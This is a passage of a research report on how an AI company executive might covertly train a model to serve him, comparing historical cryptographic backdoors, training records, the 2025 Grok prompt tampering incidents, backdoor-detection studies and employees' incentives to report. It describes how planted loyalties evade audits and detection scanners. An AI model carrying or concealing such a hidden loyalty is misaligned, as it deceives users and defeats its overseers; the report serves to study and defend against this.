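| Proof | February 2020 | September 2013, strong but not conclusive | March 29, 2024 |
| What produced the proof | Leaked internal histories | Leaked NSA documents | An outsider's examination of the program |
| From suspicion to proof | About 43 years | About 6 years | Days or weeks |

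Technical evidence quickly proved intent only when the fault had no innocent explanation. Freund found code that nobody would have written by accident. The engineers at Crypto AG found weak designs, which can also result from incompetence, and Shumow and Ferguson showed only that a backdoor was possible. In the last two cases, proof of intent had to come from the intelligence services' own documents, although customers had had the rigged products for years.

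If a company found training examples that praised a teapot museum whenever a user named a particular town, it would have trouble explaining them as an accident. But a slight general preference for an executive could pass as an accident of training, which is how xAI described Grok 4's habit of consulting Elon Musk's views. An auditor who can only question a model may therefore be able to raise a suspicion but not prove it.

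Suspicion drove the BND out of Crypto AG, cost the company customers, and led some security specialists to avoid Dual_EC_DRBG, but it did not end either practice. People who could have acted often relied on someone else's judgement, as RSA did with NIST and Linde did with his customers. Others had something to gain from silence. Swiss intelligence used the rigged machines, and the Argentine navy wanted to. A government that discovered a secret loyalty in a widely used model might also prefer exploiting it to announcing it.

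State protection helped the two longer secrets last. The BND could pay for Bühler's release, and the CIA could keep a struggling company in business. Secrecy laws also applied to many of the people who knew. According to the Daily Herald, most of the Crypto AG executives involved acted from political conviction and took no extra money. An AI company executive would have money and the power to fire people, but he could not have a leaker prosecuted for revealing state secrets. Few employees would see his private advantage as a cause worth serving.

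Outside inspection tended to shorten these secrets. Anyone could read the mathematics of Dual_EC_DRBG, and the public warning came 14 months after NIST published it, whereas finding the flaw in a Crypto AG machine took a buyer with skilled code-breakers. Freund could install xz utils, time it and take it apart without asking permission. Still, Jia Tan worked in public view for more than two years before the harmful release. Freund found the code because it slowed down his login, so the secret might have lasted much longer if the code had run a little faster.

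The most open product was also the one without known state backing, so these three cases cannot show how much of the difference came from openness and how much from state protection. The comparison does suggest that commercial models fall in between, because outsiders can question them but cannot read their purposes the way Freund could read a program.

### How close are these cases to an executive's order?

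Crypto AG is the closest match to an executive's secret order, especially before 1970. Hagelin owned and ran the company, made a private agreement with a government, hid it from his staff and his son, and needed only a few people to carry it out. The later period is similar too, since a chief executive and one trusted expert kept about 250 colleagues from learning the purpose of their work. But the government wanted the secret kept as much as Hagelin did, and it supplied the difficult mathematics. An executive who wanted a model to be loyal to himself would have no such partner. He would also have to deceive his own board, whereas Crypto AG's real owners ordered the deception.

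The RSA case is partly comparable. RSA's business leaders could commit the company to a technical choice without its engineers asking why, and an executive's instruction might pass through an AI company the same way. However, the NSA needed to get its constants accepted only once, while a model's loyalty may need to be renewed in each version.

xz utils is the weakest match for an executive, because Jia Tan had no authority over anyone and had to earn trust over about two years. It is closer to the case of a skilled employee who acts alone, or of the one technical accomplice an executive might recruit. An employee would begin with much of the trust that Jia Tan had to build.

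All three cases are known because they were exposed, and there is direct evidence of similar ones that were not. The CIA secretly owned more than one encryption company. Swiss television identified another, Omnisec, in November 2020, nine months after the Crypto AG story, and only because the parliamentary inquiry had come across it. Crypto Museum lists a third company that the agencies owned but does not name it.

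## What records would a covert change leave, and could an executive remove them?

In the Crypto AG and Dual_EC_DRBG cases, proof of intent came from documents that intelligence services had written for their own use. An AI company keeps far more records than that, and its software creates many of them automatically. A code repository stores each edit with its author and time, and the scheduling system lists who ran which training job. An executive who ordered a secret loyalty would leave traces in several of these systems, and probably couldn't change those records without asking the people who run the systems.

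### What a training change leaves behind

AI companies publish little about how long they keep their records, so the last column of the table is only a rough guide based on common practice at software companies.

| Record | What it would show | Who can usually read it | How long it usually lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Which examples entered the mix, where they came from and who added them | Data engineers, fine-tuning researchers | As long as the data set, if the company records it at all |
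| Code and configuration history | Edits to training scripts, settings and system prompts, with author and time | Most engineers on the project | As long as the repository |
| Job scheduling and compute accounting | Who started a run, when, and on how many processors | Infrastructure staff; managers see totals | Months for details, years for totals |
| Experiment logs | The settings, data and scores of each run | The research team, sometimes the whole company | Often years, because researchers reuse them |
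| Checkpoints and their hashes | The model at one point in training, and whether the file has changed since | The few people with access to weights | Years for released models; many intermediate copies go sooner, to save space |
| Access logs | Who opened or copied data and weights | Security staff | Months to a few years |
| Approvals | Who allowed a data set or a release, and on what evidence | Managers, release staff, auditors | Usually years |
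| Messages | What people asked for, and sometimes why | The people in the conversation; lawyers and security staff in an investigation | From weeks to indefinitely, depending on policy |

Few of these records would reveal the purpose of a change on their own. Compute accounting might show that a researcher used 256 processors for a day, which is normal at a large AI company. But the experiment log for that job should list the data set, and the data lineage should identify who supplied it. An investigator with all three could trace a suspicious model to an employee. A run in the scheduling log whose data nobody can produce would also be informative, because someone would have to explain the gap.

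Data lineage is the most useful of these records for finding a covert change, but it may also be the least complete. Forethought's January 2026 note on data poisoning describes three levels of protection. At the strongest, a company tracks all its training data in a tamper-proof way, audits the finished model, and prevents anyone from replacing a deployed model. The middle level omits the data tracking, and the weakest includes only the audit. The note tentatively places the leading companies at the weakest level, but this is an outsider's guess in what the note calls rough research.

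### Could the executive have the records removed?

An executive can give orders to everyone who maintains these systems, but he rarely has the access or skill to edit them himself. He would have to ask an administrator, whose action would normally go into another log, which a different team may hold. Even then, copies of the deleted records could survive in backups or on the computers of engineers, who often keep the full code history.

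A request to remove part of a training history also reveals more than most of what bystanders see. An infrastructure engineer who keeps a covert run going learns almost nothing from it, but if a senior person asks them to remove the record of that run, they learn that it matters and that somebody wants to hide it.

The extended version of Grimes's formula can estimate how much asking others to remove records would raise the chance of exposure. With two participants, 100 bystanders and the earlier illustrative values, that chance was 27% over two years. Suppose the executive asks three administrators to remove records, and each has a 50% chance of realising why and, if they do, a 10% chance of telling someone who can act. Together they add 0.15 to the total hazard, which raises the chance of exposure to 37%. The 50% is a guess. If it were 10%, the chance of exposure would be about 29%.

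An executive who left the records alone would not need to involve anyone else. But the records help a defender only if somebody reads them, and people seldom check the origins of a model that seems to work. Records are therefore more likely to prove an existing suspicion than to raise a new one.

Records also have to last long enough to be useful. Six years passed between the public warning about Dual_EC_DRBG and the documents that all but confirmed it, and an access log kept for one year would have been gone by then. To protect itself against its own leaders, a company could have its board set the retention periods, so that no executive could shorten them alone.

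### What happened at xAI in 2025

Two changes to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, show how these records can work. Both were made in the system prompt, so neither required training.

In February 2025 a user known as Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of an instruction telling Grok 3 to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, according to VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources*. By February 23, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin had confirmed the change and said the company had reversed it once users reported it, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). He blamed an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI, Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. According to eWeek, he said the employee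 had not asked for confirmation, code reviewers had missed the change, and Musk had played no part in it.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. For a few hours that day, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to a question about a baseball player's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). In a May 16 statement reported in The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), xAI attributed the behaviour to an unauthorized modification. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that whoever made the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised further checks and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. It did not say who was responsible, according to Neowin's *Criticism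 leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025).

Users noticed the May change within hours because it affected so many conversations. The February instruction was less conspicuous, but it was written in plain English that a curious user could retrieve. A loyalty trained into the weights has no such text to find, and a narrow one would show up in few conversations, so neither case is much evidence of how quickly the public would notice a trained loyalty.

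Both cases suggest that the internal records worked. Within days, xAI could attribute the February change to a particular employee and date the May change almost to the minute. But outsiders had only the company's word for who had acted and why. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted longstanding questions about whether Musk or his lieutenants had interfered with Grok's answers for political reasons. None of these accounts contains evidence that Musk ordered either change.

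After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and invited the public to comment on each change, according to its statement in IT-Online. This is an improvement, because anyone could see a later edit of the same kind.

The public list of prompts was less useful for judging the July 2025 case, in which Grok 4 looked up Musk's views and xAI called this unintended. Outsiders can use such a list to check whether a prompt told the model to do this, but not what the model learned from its training data. To check xAI's explanation, they would have needed Grok 4's training records.

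### Recording what went into a model

Banerjee and Aarne propose records that would make such a check possible. The simplest is a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. If a company signs the hash of each approved checkpoint, anyone with access can later confirm that the model serving customers is the approved one. Banerjee and Aarne suggest repeating this check periodically after release, ideally through a channel built into the hardware.

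Signing would prevent someone from quietly substituting a different model, but it would do nothing about a loyalty already in the checkpoint when the company approved it. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend keeping records of the training data, with storage that nobody can overwrite, a log of every filter or change applied to a data set, and several copies in different places. For synthetic data, the log should identify which model wrote each example, because a compromised model could pass its loyalty on through the data it produces.

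They also consider saving the model's state at each training step, along with the data used in that step, but warn that this would take an enormous amount of storage. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, so saving the weights alone at each of 10,000 steps would take 20,000 terabytes.

The training text is tiny by comparison. If each of the 60,000 conversations in Lamerton and Roger's loyalty experiment ran to 2,000 tokens, they would take up about half a gigabyte. A company could keep every fine-tuning data set it used for very little money. Reinforcement learning is harder to record because the model writes new answers throughout the run, but the tasks and the scoring code are small. Storage costs explain why a company might not save every intermediate model, but they are a poor reason for not knowing what went into post-training.

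A complete record would also help later. Researchers have produced poisoned data that passes the filters they tested, so a filter that finds nothing is weak evidence that the data is clean. If the company has kept the data, it can search again when it has better tools or knows what behaviour to look for. Banerjee and Aarne think this later search is more tractable than filtering everything in advance.

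Some researchers hope to let an outsider verify that the declared data produced the model, using a method called proof of training data. The company would give the outsider a record of the training run, and the outsider would repeat parts of it and compare the results. Banerjee and Aarne point out that training the same model twice doesn't normally give exactly the same weights. An auditor who cannot reproduce a run may struggle to rule out foul play. They call for research into training that others can repeat exactly.

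A few hundred planted examples can be enough for a simple backdoor, so a check that tolerates small differences between runs may not detect them. Even a perfect proof would show only that the record is complete, so somebody would still have to read it to find any examples that favour the executive.

Banerjee and Aarne say that a published framework defines security levels for protecting model weights from theft, but that nothing equivalent exists for protecting a model from tampering. They recommend that NIST, which published and later withdrew Dual_EC_DRBG, write a voluntary framework for tampering. They accept that many of their measures would slow developers down, and think companies won't adopt them until they become easier to use.

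### Approvals that bind an executive

Banerjee and Aarne want at least two people to authorize every change to a training data set, update to the data filters, and model release. The release log should include who approved the release, what tests the company ran, and how the model is meant to behave. An auditor could then compare the model's intended and real behaviour, and would know whom to ask about any difference.

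The Grok incidents show that a review rule can fail even against an ordinary employee. Reviewers missed the February change, and someone bypassed review in May. An executive is harder to stop because he has authority over the reviewers. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives for particular scrutiny.

Multi-party authorization constrains an executive only if the software enforces it and the second person doesn't depend on him. If the rule exists only in a policy document, the chief executive can make exceptions for himself. The serving system could, for example, reject any checkpoint without two valid signatures, one of them from someone who reports to the board. The company may need an emergency override to fix a failing product at night, but each use could automatically notify the board.

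The starting estimate assumed no enforced approval rule, and adding one would raise the number of people required. If one independent person must approve the data and another the release, the executive has to deceive or recruit both. Choosing approvers at random increases the number of people the executive might have to approach. With a pool of ten, an executive who had won over one approver would have a one-in-ten chance of getting that person for a given request.

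When AI agents make thousands of changes a day, people who have to approve them all will stop reading them. It would make more sense to reserve two-person approval for changes that can alter a model's character, such as new post-training data, reward models and system prompts. Someone other than the executive should decide which changes belong on that list.

### Would embedded evaluators see the records?

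Anthropic's planned outside evaluators would have about the same access as its internal risk assessment teams, so whether they could read the records in the table depends on what those teams can see. Risk assessors need test results and access to models, but they may never have needed access logs, data lineage or a chief executive's requests to staff. The plan's stated aims could cover such records but don't guarantee access to them.

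To detect a secret loyalty, evaluators would need to be able to choose a released model themselves and trace it back through its approvals, runs and data. The system itself would also need to notify them of deleted records, because they could hardly ask about a record they didn't know had existed.

An evaluator who sees a record may also not be free to describe it. METR's assessment of Anthropic showed that a company may remove the most informative evidence before publication, citing commercial sensitivity. An evaluator who found signs of a secret loyalty would need the right to report them to someone outside the executive's control, even if the company considered the details commercially sensitive.

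A few evaluators with that right could matter more than many employees. Suppose five evaluators each have a 5% chance a year of noticing a loyalty and an 80% chance of reporting it. They would add 0.2 to the yearly hazard, twice as much as the 100 bystanders in the earlier example, and raise the chance of exposure over two years from 27% to 51%. These values are illustrative, and the formula treats the evaluators as independent, which overstates the chance of exposure if they all read the same records.

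### The model as evidence

The model itself is also a record, and an executive cannot recall it once other people have copies. In February 2026 Microsoft published a method for finding backdoors using only a model's files. The method, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), builds on the finding that a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples used to train the backdoor.

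Their scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and samples 510 continuations. Some reproduce training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring fragments and tests how the model responds to each. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt, make its output more predictable and change what it writes. Finally, it adds the ten best candidates to ordinary questions and checks whether the answers change sharply.

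The team tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had made themselves. It detected 36 of the 41 that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase and five of the six that had learned to write insecure code when given a trigger. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in a sample that small. At that rate, a company scanning hundreds of clean checkpoints would get dozens of false alarms.

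In the five missed models with fixed phrases, either the scanner failed to isolate the trigger from the text the model had leaked, or the trigger did not reach the final ten candidates. Microsoft says that the method works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, that it may miss other kinds of backdoor, and that it needs the model's files. Outsiders can therefore use it on openly available models but not on a commercial model that they can only query. A developer could scan its own models, but that again raises the problem of who at the company would do the scanning and whom they would report to.

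An independent test was less encouraging. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model they had backdoored and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the backdoor's training examples. Their own method doesn't depend on memorisation. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The imitation never learns the hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts don't trigger it. The two models then differ most on prompts at or near the trigger, so an auditor can use the differences to search for it.

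One of their test models is fairly close to a narrow loyalty. It gave politically slanted answers only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked for a position on policy. The team ranked 518 groups of prompts by how much the two models differed on them. The ranking scored about 0.63 for putting relevant groups at the top, where 1 is perfect and a random order scores 0.31. But the pool included a few groups that the researchers had chosen because they were close to a trigger. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which seems fair for politics but less certain for an obscure subject such as a teapot museum.

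Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger from a model's internals when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

An auditor who can only question a model is more likely to find a hidden loyalty if they know whom it might serve. In the short tests that Lamerton and Roger ran, none of five questioning techniques revealed the loyalty until the auditor knew which politician it served. After that, direct questions revealed it in 7% to 17% of attempts on the four main models, but in only 0% to 3% on the three models whose planted examples were mixed into a much larger amount of ordinary data. A company has a short list of senior executives, so an auditor could test each name and compare the results with those for people of similar standing who have no connection to the company. This wouldn't find a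 loyalty to someone not on the list, and each name would need many attempts because detection rates are low.

When Microsoft's approach works, the leaked training example is close to documentary evidence, so it can help prove intent as well as raise suspicion.

Stored checkpoints could show when the behaviour entered the model. An investigator with 1,000 checkpoints in order, and a test that reliably revealed the loyalty, could test the middle one, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on. About ten tests would find the first affected checkpoint, provided the loyalty did not fade after it appeared. If the company still had the job log for that stretch of training, the investigator could use it to identify the run and the account that started it, and so find a person to interview.

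## Why might an employee who noticed stay silent?

Records help an investigator only after somebody has raised a suspicion. In the earlier example, a bystander who realised what was happening had a 10% chance of telling someone who could act, but that figure was a guess, and it combined several separate decisions.

### How the chances multiply

An employee who sees something odd must pass five more steps before anyone else hears of it. The table gives an illustrative chance of passing each one. Each chance applies only to people who passed the previous step, so the chances can be multiplied even if the steps affect one another.

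| Step | What the employee has to conclude | Illustrative chance | Left out of 10,000 bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing an anomaly | This answer, file or training run is odd | 5% a year | 500 |
| Judging it deliberate | Somebody meant it to happen | 20% | 100 |
| Judging it wrong | It isn't a legitimate business decision | 80% | 80 |
| Believing that telling will help | Somebody will act on the report | 50% | 40 |
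| Accepting the cost | The risk to job and money is worth it | 40% | 16 |
| Finding someone to tell | A person the executive doesn't control will listen | 60% | About 10 |

The first two steps together give a bystander a 1% chance a year of realising, and the last four give a 9.6% chance of then telling. These values nearly reproduce the earlier example. About one bystander in 1,000 would speak in a given year, and among 100 bystanders, the chance that at least one would speak is a little over 9%.

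Because the chances multiply, a company that raised each of the last four by a quarter (from 40% to 50%, for example) would raise the chance of telling from 9.6% to about 23%.

Research on other workplaces supports the idea that the steps before a report matter. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, Marcia Miceli and her co-authors suggested in 2012 that organisations were concentrating on protecting people after they report and neglecting what comes before. Employees need to know what counts as sufficient evidence and to feel they have some leverage, and colleagues who dismiss a concern can stop them from reporting it.

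### Predictions and behaviour in a 2012 experiment

People are poor at predicting whether they would speak up. *To defy or not to defy* (Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange, 2012) tested this at a university in Amsterdam. A stern, formally dressed experimenter told each student about an earlier sensory deprivation study in which the participants had panicked, some had hallucinated, and the researchers had ignored two requests to stop. He wanted to repeat it on students, and asked each student to write an enthusiastic message recommending the study to fellow students they had just named, without mentioning the harm. He then left the student alone, first for three minutes to think and later for seven minutes in a room with a computer, a mailbox and forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee.

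Of the 149 participants, 76.5% wrote the message, 14.1% refused, and 9.4% reported the study. A separate group of 138 students read a description of the situation and predicted what they would do. Of these, 3.6% expected to write the message, 31.9% expected to refuse, and 64.5% expected to report the study, about seven times the share who did so in the laboratory. The students were a little more realistic about others, but they still expected 37.3% of average students to report it.

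Personality tests did not distinguish the people who reported from those who complied or refused. Only 14 people reported, so the study could have missed real differences, but the result suggests that an executive would struggle to pick helpers who would keep quiet, as would a company trying to hire people who would speak up.

Nine of the 14 reporters wrote the message and then reported the study anonymously, so a person who does what an executive asks may still reveal it. Only five of the 26 people who refused to write the message reported the study. Bocchiaro and colleagues suggest that the others may not have realised they could do more than refuse. An employee who declined to help with a secret loyalty might also feel that declining was enough.

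The 9.4% is close to the 10% in the worked example, but with so few reports, it is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 6% and 15%, even for students in the same situation. Reporting was also easier for the students than it would be for an employee. The experimenter admitted that he was worried about the study, an anonymous form lay within reach, and nobody's salary was at stake. But the students had only about ten minutes, while an employee might have months to consult a friend or look for more evidence.

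The situation also affects how many people obey. In an earlier experiment, *Defying unjust authority* (2010), Bocchiaro and Zimbardo told participants to make increasingly hostile comments to another person, and only 30% continued to the end. Those comments were plainly unkind, whereas the message to fellow students was ordinary writing with a hidden harm. An order to add some training examples looks more like the message.

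### A bug, a product decision or a secret

Employees of AI companies have particular trouble judging whether a model's odd behaviour is deliberate, because models often behave oddly by accident. An evaluator who saw a model praise a teapot museum might suppose that the company had a partnership with the museum, that the training data included too many travel blogs, or that a colleague was testing how well the company tracked its data. Asking may not settle the matter, as the engineers at Crypto AG found.

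An employee who notices a deliberate tilt in the model may still think the decision belongs to somebody else. In its *Raising Concerns Policy*, OpenAI (2026) asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it came from good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If it did, disagreement alone doesn't mean that something has gone wrong. This is sensible advice for most disputes, but an employee can't judge the intent behind an order if the executive has hidden its purpose.

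An employee who believes in the company's mission may excuse what he has seen. Many people join an AI company because they think the technology will be very important and that their employer will handle it better than others would. Such an employee might decide that a scandal would mainly help a less careful competitor, and so think it right to say nothing even if he believes the executive did wrong.

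### What speaking can cost

Bocchiaro and colleagues cite Alford's finding that at least half of whistleblowers lose their jobs, and another researcher's observation that bankruptcy, depression and alcoholism often follow. Dyck, Morse and Zingales also recorded dismissals among employees who exposed corporate fraud. These accounts could overstate the usual harm, because whistleblowers who suffered little may be harder for researchers to find. But an employee deciding whether to report will probably have heard about the worst cases.

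Fear is common outside the AI industry too. Outten & Golden's *National Survey Signals Workplace Ethics Are Near an Inflection Point* (2026) found that a third of more than 1,000 Americans feared negative consequences if they reported misconduct. The firm practises employment law, so it has an interest in the subject. At AI companies, people seem to worry less about dismissal than about less obvious penalties. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign statement from 2025, expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels. Another felt uncomfortable even asking how the channels worked. An employee who lost interesting projects or computing power after a report would struggle to prove why.

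Several other risks of speaking up are unusually high in this industry. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a researcher's next manager may well know the last one. Some staff depend on their employer for a visa, and dismissal could force them to leave the country. Much of an employee's pay may be equity in the company, which would lose value if the secret came out. If equity made up 85% of a family's wealth and a scandal cut the company's value by a fifth, the family would lose 17% of its wealth even if nobody retaliated. Colleagues would lose money too, and they might blame whoever spoke up.

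Confidentiality duties make it hard for an employee to share documents like those that made Edward Snowden's account convincing. OpenAI treats taking documents outside its systems as theft, unless the law protects it, and treats leaks to the media as misconduct. An employee may therefore have to choose between making a claim with little evidence and seriously breaking the rules.

### The OpenAI exit agreements

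In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had tied departing employees' equity to their silence. Staff earned the equity over several years and assumed that it was theirs once it had vested. OpenAI's termination papers required them to sign a release within 60 days to keep it. The agreement that leavers had to sign banned them from criticising the company for life, according to a passage of the first Vox article that Willison (2024) reproduced. Even admitting that the agreement existed would break it.

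In two cases the papers expired after seven days, and OpenAI resisted when departing employees asked for more time to consult a lawyer. Most people signed. When one former employee refused and took legal advice, OpenAI told him he could not take part in future share sales. Shares in a private company are hard to sell outside the occasional sales the company organises, so he could have kept his equity but been unable to turn it into money.

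The incorporation documents of the company that held the equity went further than the exit agreement, allowing OpenAI to reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its sole discretion. An uninvolved employee who suspected an executive would have more to fear from this, because the executive could dismiss him and also take equity he had already earned.

The day after the first article, chief executive Sam Altman apologised. He said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published documents showing that Altman had signed the incorporation papers in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a separation letter that stated the threat plainly. Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman had known. He may have signed without reading every clause, but OpenAI did not directly answer when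 Vox asked how the clauses had got into the documents without his knowledge.

On May 23, 2024, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed a separation agreement. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure paperwork and released former employees from existing clauses unless they were mutual, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

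Kwon said the equity provision dated from 2019, so it lasted about five years before the press reported it, even though departing employees had it in writing. The case suggests that money and a secrecy clause can keep a fairly large group quiet for years. But within days of the first article, Vox had hundreds of pages of documents, and in less than a week OpenAI had reversed its policy.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI without signing, estimated in an online discussion started by simeon_c that the equity would have made up at least 85% of his family's wealth. He wanted to stay free to criticise the company, though he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. OpenAI's later promise covered people who had not signed, so he may not have lost the money. He was still bound by the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. Another participant had noticed that people with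 such agreements tend to avoid the legal uncertainty by sharing almost nothing about the company.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, according to TIME, and the other two were from Google DeepMind. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

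The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to share that knowledge with governments. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but confidentiality agreements stop them from raising concerns with anyone except the company. The signatories considered ordinary whistleblower protection inadequate because it covers illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

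The 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked AI companies for four commitments. Companies should not ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested money. They should set up a verifiably anonymous way for employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They should support open criticism, as long as employees protect trade secrets. They should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. The signatories accepted that, once a good anonymous process existed, employees should try it first.

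The signatures also give some indication of how risky it was to speak. Four of the five signatories who still worked at an AI company withheld their names, compared with two of the eight who had left. The one current employee who gave his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. All six anonymous signatories were from OpenAI, which had changed its exit terms less than two weeks earlier.

The public accusations were mild. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint by Kokotajlo in the accompanying press coverage. He said some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer thought the signatories' agreements might have kept them from saying more. Readers could not tell whether the signatories were withholding something serious or had nothing worse to report.

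### Where an employee can report now

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI published its internal reporting policy in October 2024 and that Anthropic was preparing to become the second major developer to do so. In the summer of 2025, five of the six leading companies had still not published theirs, according to *Call on AI Companies*, a campaign by the AI Whistleblowing Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that Anthropic's policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. It is unclear whether an executive's secret order would count as a breach.

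The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 and had not explained why. Google's general code of conduct does list reporting channels and forbid retaliation. At least one company said in the institute's survey, published in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), that board members and an independent third party can receive reports. Those two routes matter most here because managers, lawyers and personnel staff usually all work under the executive.

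Under OpenAI's January 2026 policy, the handling of a report can depend heavily on its label. For "misconduct", which includes self-dealing and using company resources for personal purposes, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, check the investigators for conflicts of interest, and give an update within 30 days. For an "AI safety concern", such as biased output or weak control of data, the compliance team asks whether the right decision makers are handling the matter with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. A covert loyalty could fit either category. If it were treated as a safety concern, the reviewers might conclude that the decision had been made at the proper level, even though the person at that level had ordered the loyalty.

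Staff can report to OpenAI anonymously and may go to outside authorities without telling the company first. Transformer had criticised the earlier policy because reports went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The law helps to some extent. California protects AI company staff who disclose certain dangers, and Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes significant US Justice Department awards for reporting corporate misconduct, but a secret loyalty may not break any law.

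AIWI offers outside help, including contact by encrypted message. Its founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that at least one AI company had sent it a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for published policies.

Good data on what employees know and fear would make the worked example less speculative. In June 2026, AIWI and Coventry University were still collecting answers to an anonymous survey that asks staff at six leading developers what stops them speaking up and which channels they would use. The Amsterdam experiment is a reason to be careful with the results, because people who say they would report a problem often don't. Answers about what respondents have already seen and done would be more reliable.

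### Why some people speak anyway

Some people find it too hard to stay silent. One student who reported the Amsterdam study did not want the consequences "weighing on my conscience". Students who defied the experimenter felt responsible for their actions, while those who complied tended to say that he had asked them to.

Whistleblowers usually try to solve the problem internally first. AIWI reviewed six named cases from AI and technology companies and found that all six people had used internal channels before going outside, and that each case led to some change at the company. These well-known cases are a poor sample, since reports that achieved nothing are less likely to attract attention. But Transformer's reporter, who had worked on the Snowden documents, also found that almost all his sources had tried an official channel before approaching the press.

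This habit is dangerous when the problem is an executive. He may hear of the suspicion before any outsider does, which would give him time to offer an innocent explanation, move the employee to other work or end the project. A direct channel to an independent board member would remove much of that advantage.

Some employees would have self-interested reasons to expose the executive. A senior colleague who wants his job would gain from it, and so might a team that had lost computing power to an unexplained project. The executive may have kept his helpers loyal with money and promotions, but he has no such hold over his rivals. Press coverage can also make leaking easier, since an employee who reads a reporter's first story knows whom to contact with the next one.

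Employees who have left the company risk even less by speaking out. Fortune (2025) reported in April that 12 former OpenAI employees had filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, who had by then joined Anthropic, accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew of certain company practices. Someone in Markov's position no longer depends on his old employer for a salary or promotion, and a lawsuit between competitors gives him a public place to speak. But he has also lost access to the company's records, and its lawyers can point out that he now works for a rival.

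## What does the record of AI company employees show?

AI company employees have publicly resisted or exposed their employers many times since 2018. The table lists the main cases up to November 2026. Delays are approximate where the starting date is unclear.

| Published | Case | Who took part | Time from event to publication | Announced or hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Google's work on Project Maven | About 4,000 signers, about a dozen resignations | 6 months | Unannounced, but widely discussed inside |
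| August 2018 | Google's Dragonfly search engine | One main source, then about 1,400 signers | 16 months | Hidden; a few hundred knew |
| November 2023 | OpenAI board's dismissal of Sam Altman | More than 700 signers | 3 days | Announced |
| May 2024 | OpenAI's treatment of a safety team | Two senior resignations, about six press sources | Up to 10 months | Broken public promise; the team knew |
| July 2024 | A break-in at OpenAI in 2023 | Two press sources | 15 months | Hidden from the public; the staff knew |
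| April 2025 | Meta's Llama 4 post-training | One anonymous poster | 1 day after release | Alleged hidden act, unproven |
| Early 2026 | Military use of AI | Nearly 1,000 signers | Days | Public dispute |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" letter | 1,324 signers | 1 week after a disclosed incident | Public concern |
| September 2026 | Design of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Probably months | Hidden technical secret |
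| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic | One, with two colleagues agreeing in public | None | Public concern |
| October 2026 | Dismissal of three OpenAI researchers | Three | About 1 week | Internal dispute |
| Autumn 2026 | Anthropic's draft AI bill | Unknown | Unknown | Circulated privately |
| November 2026 | Disputes over unreleased models | More than two dozen press sources | Probably weeks | Internal dispute |

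### Google in 2018

In September 2017 Google took on work for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The company did not announce its part, but employees discussed it on internal mailing lists, and Gizmodo reported it the following March. About 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. In June Google told staff it would not renew the contract.

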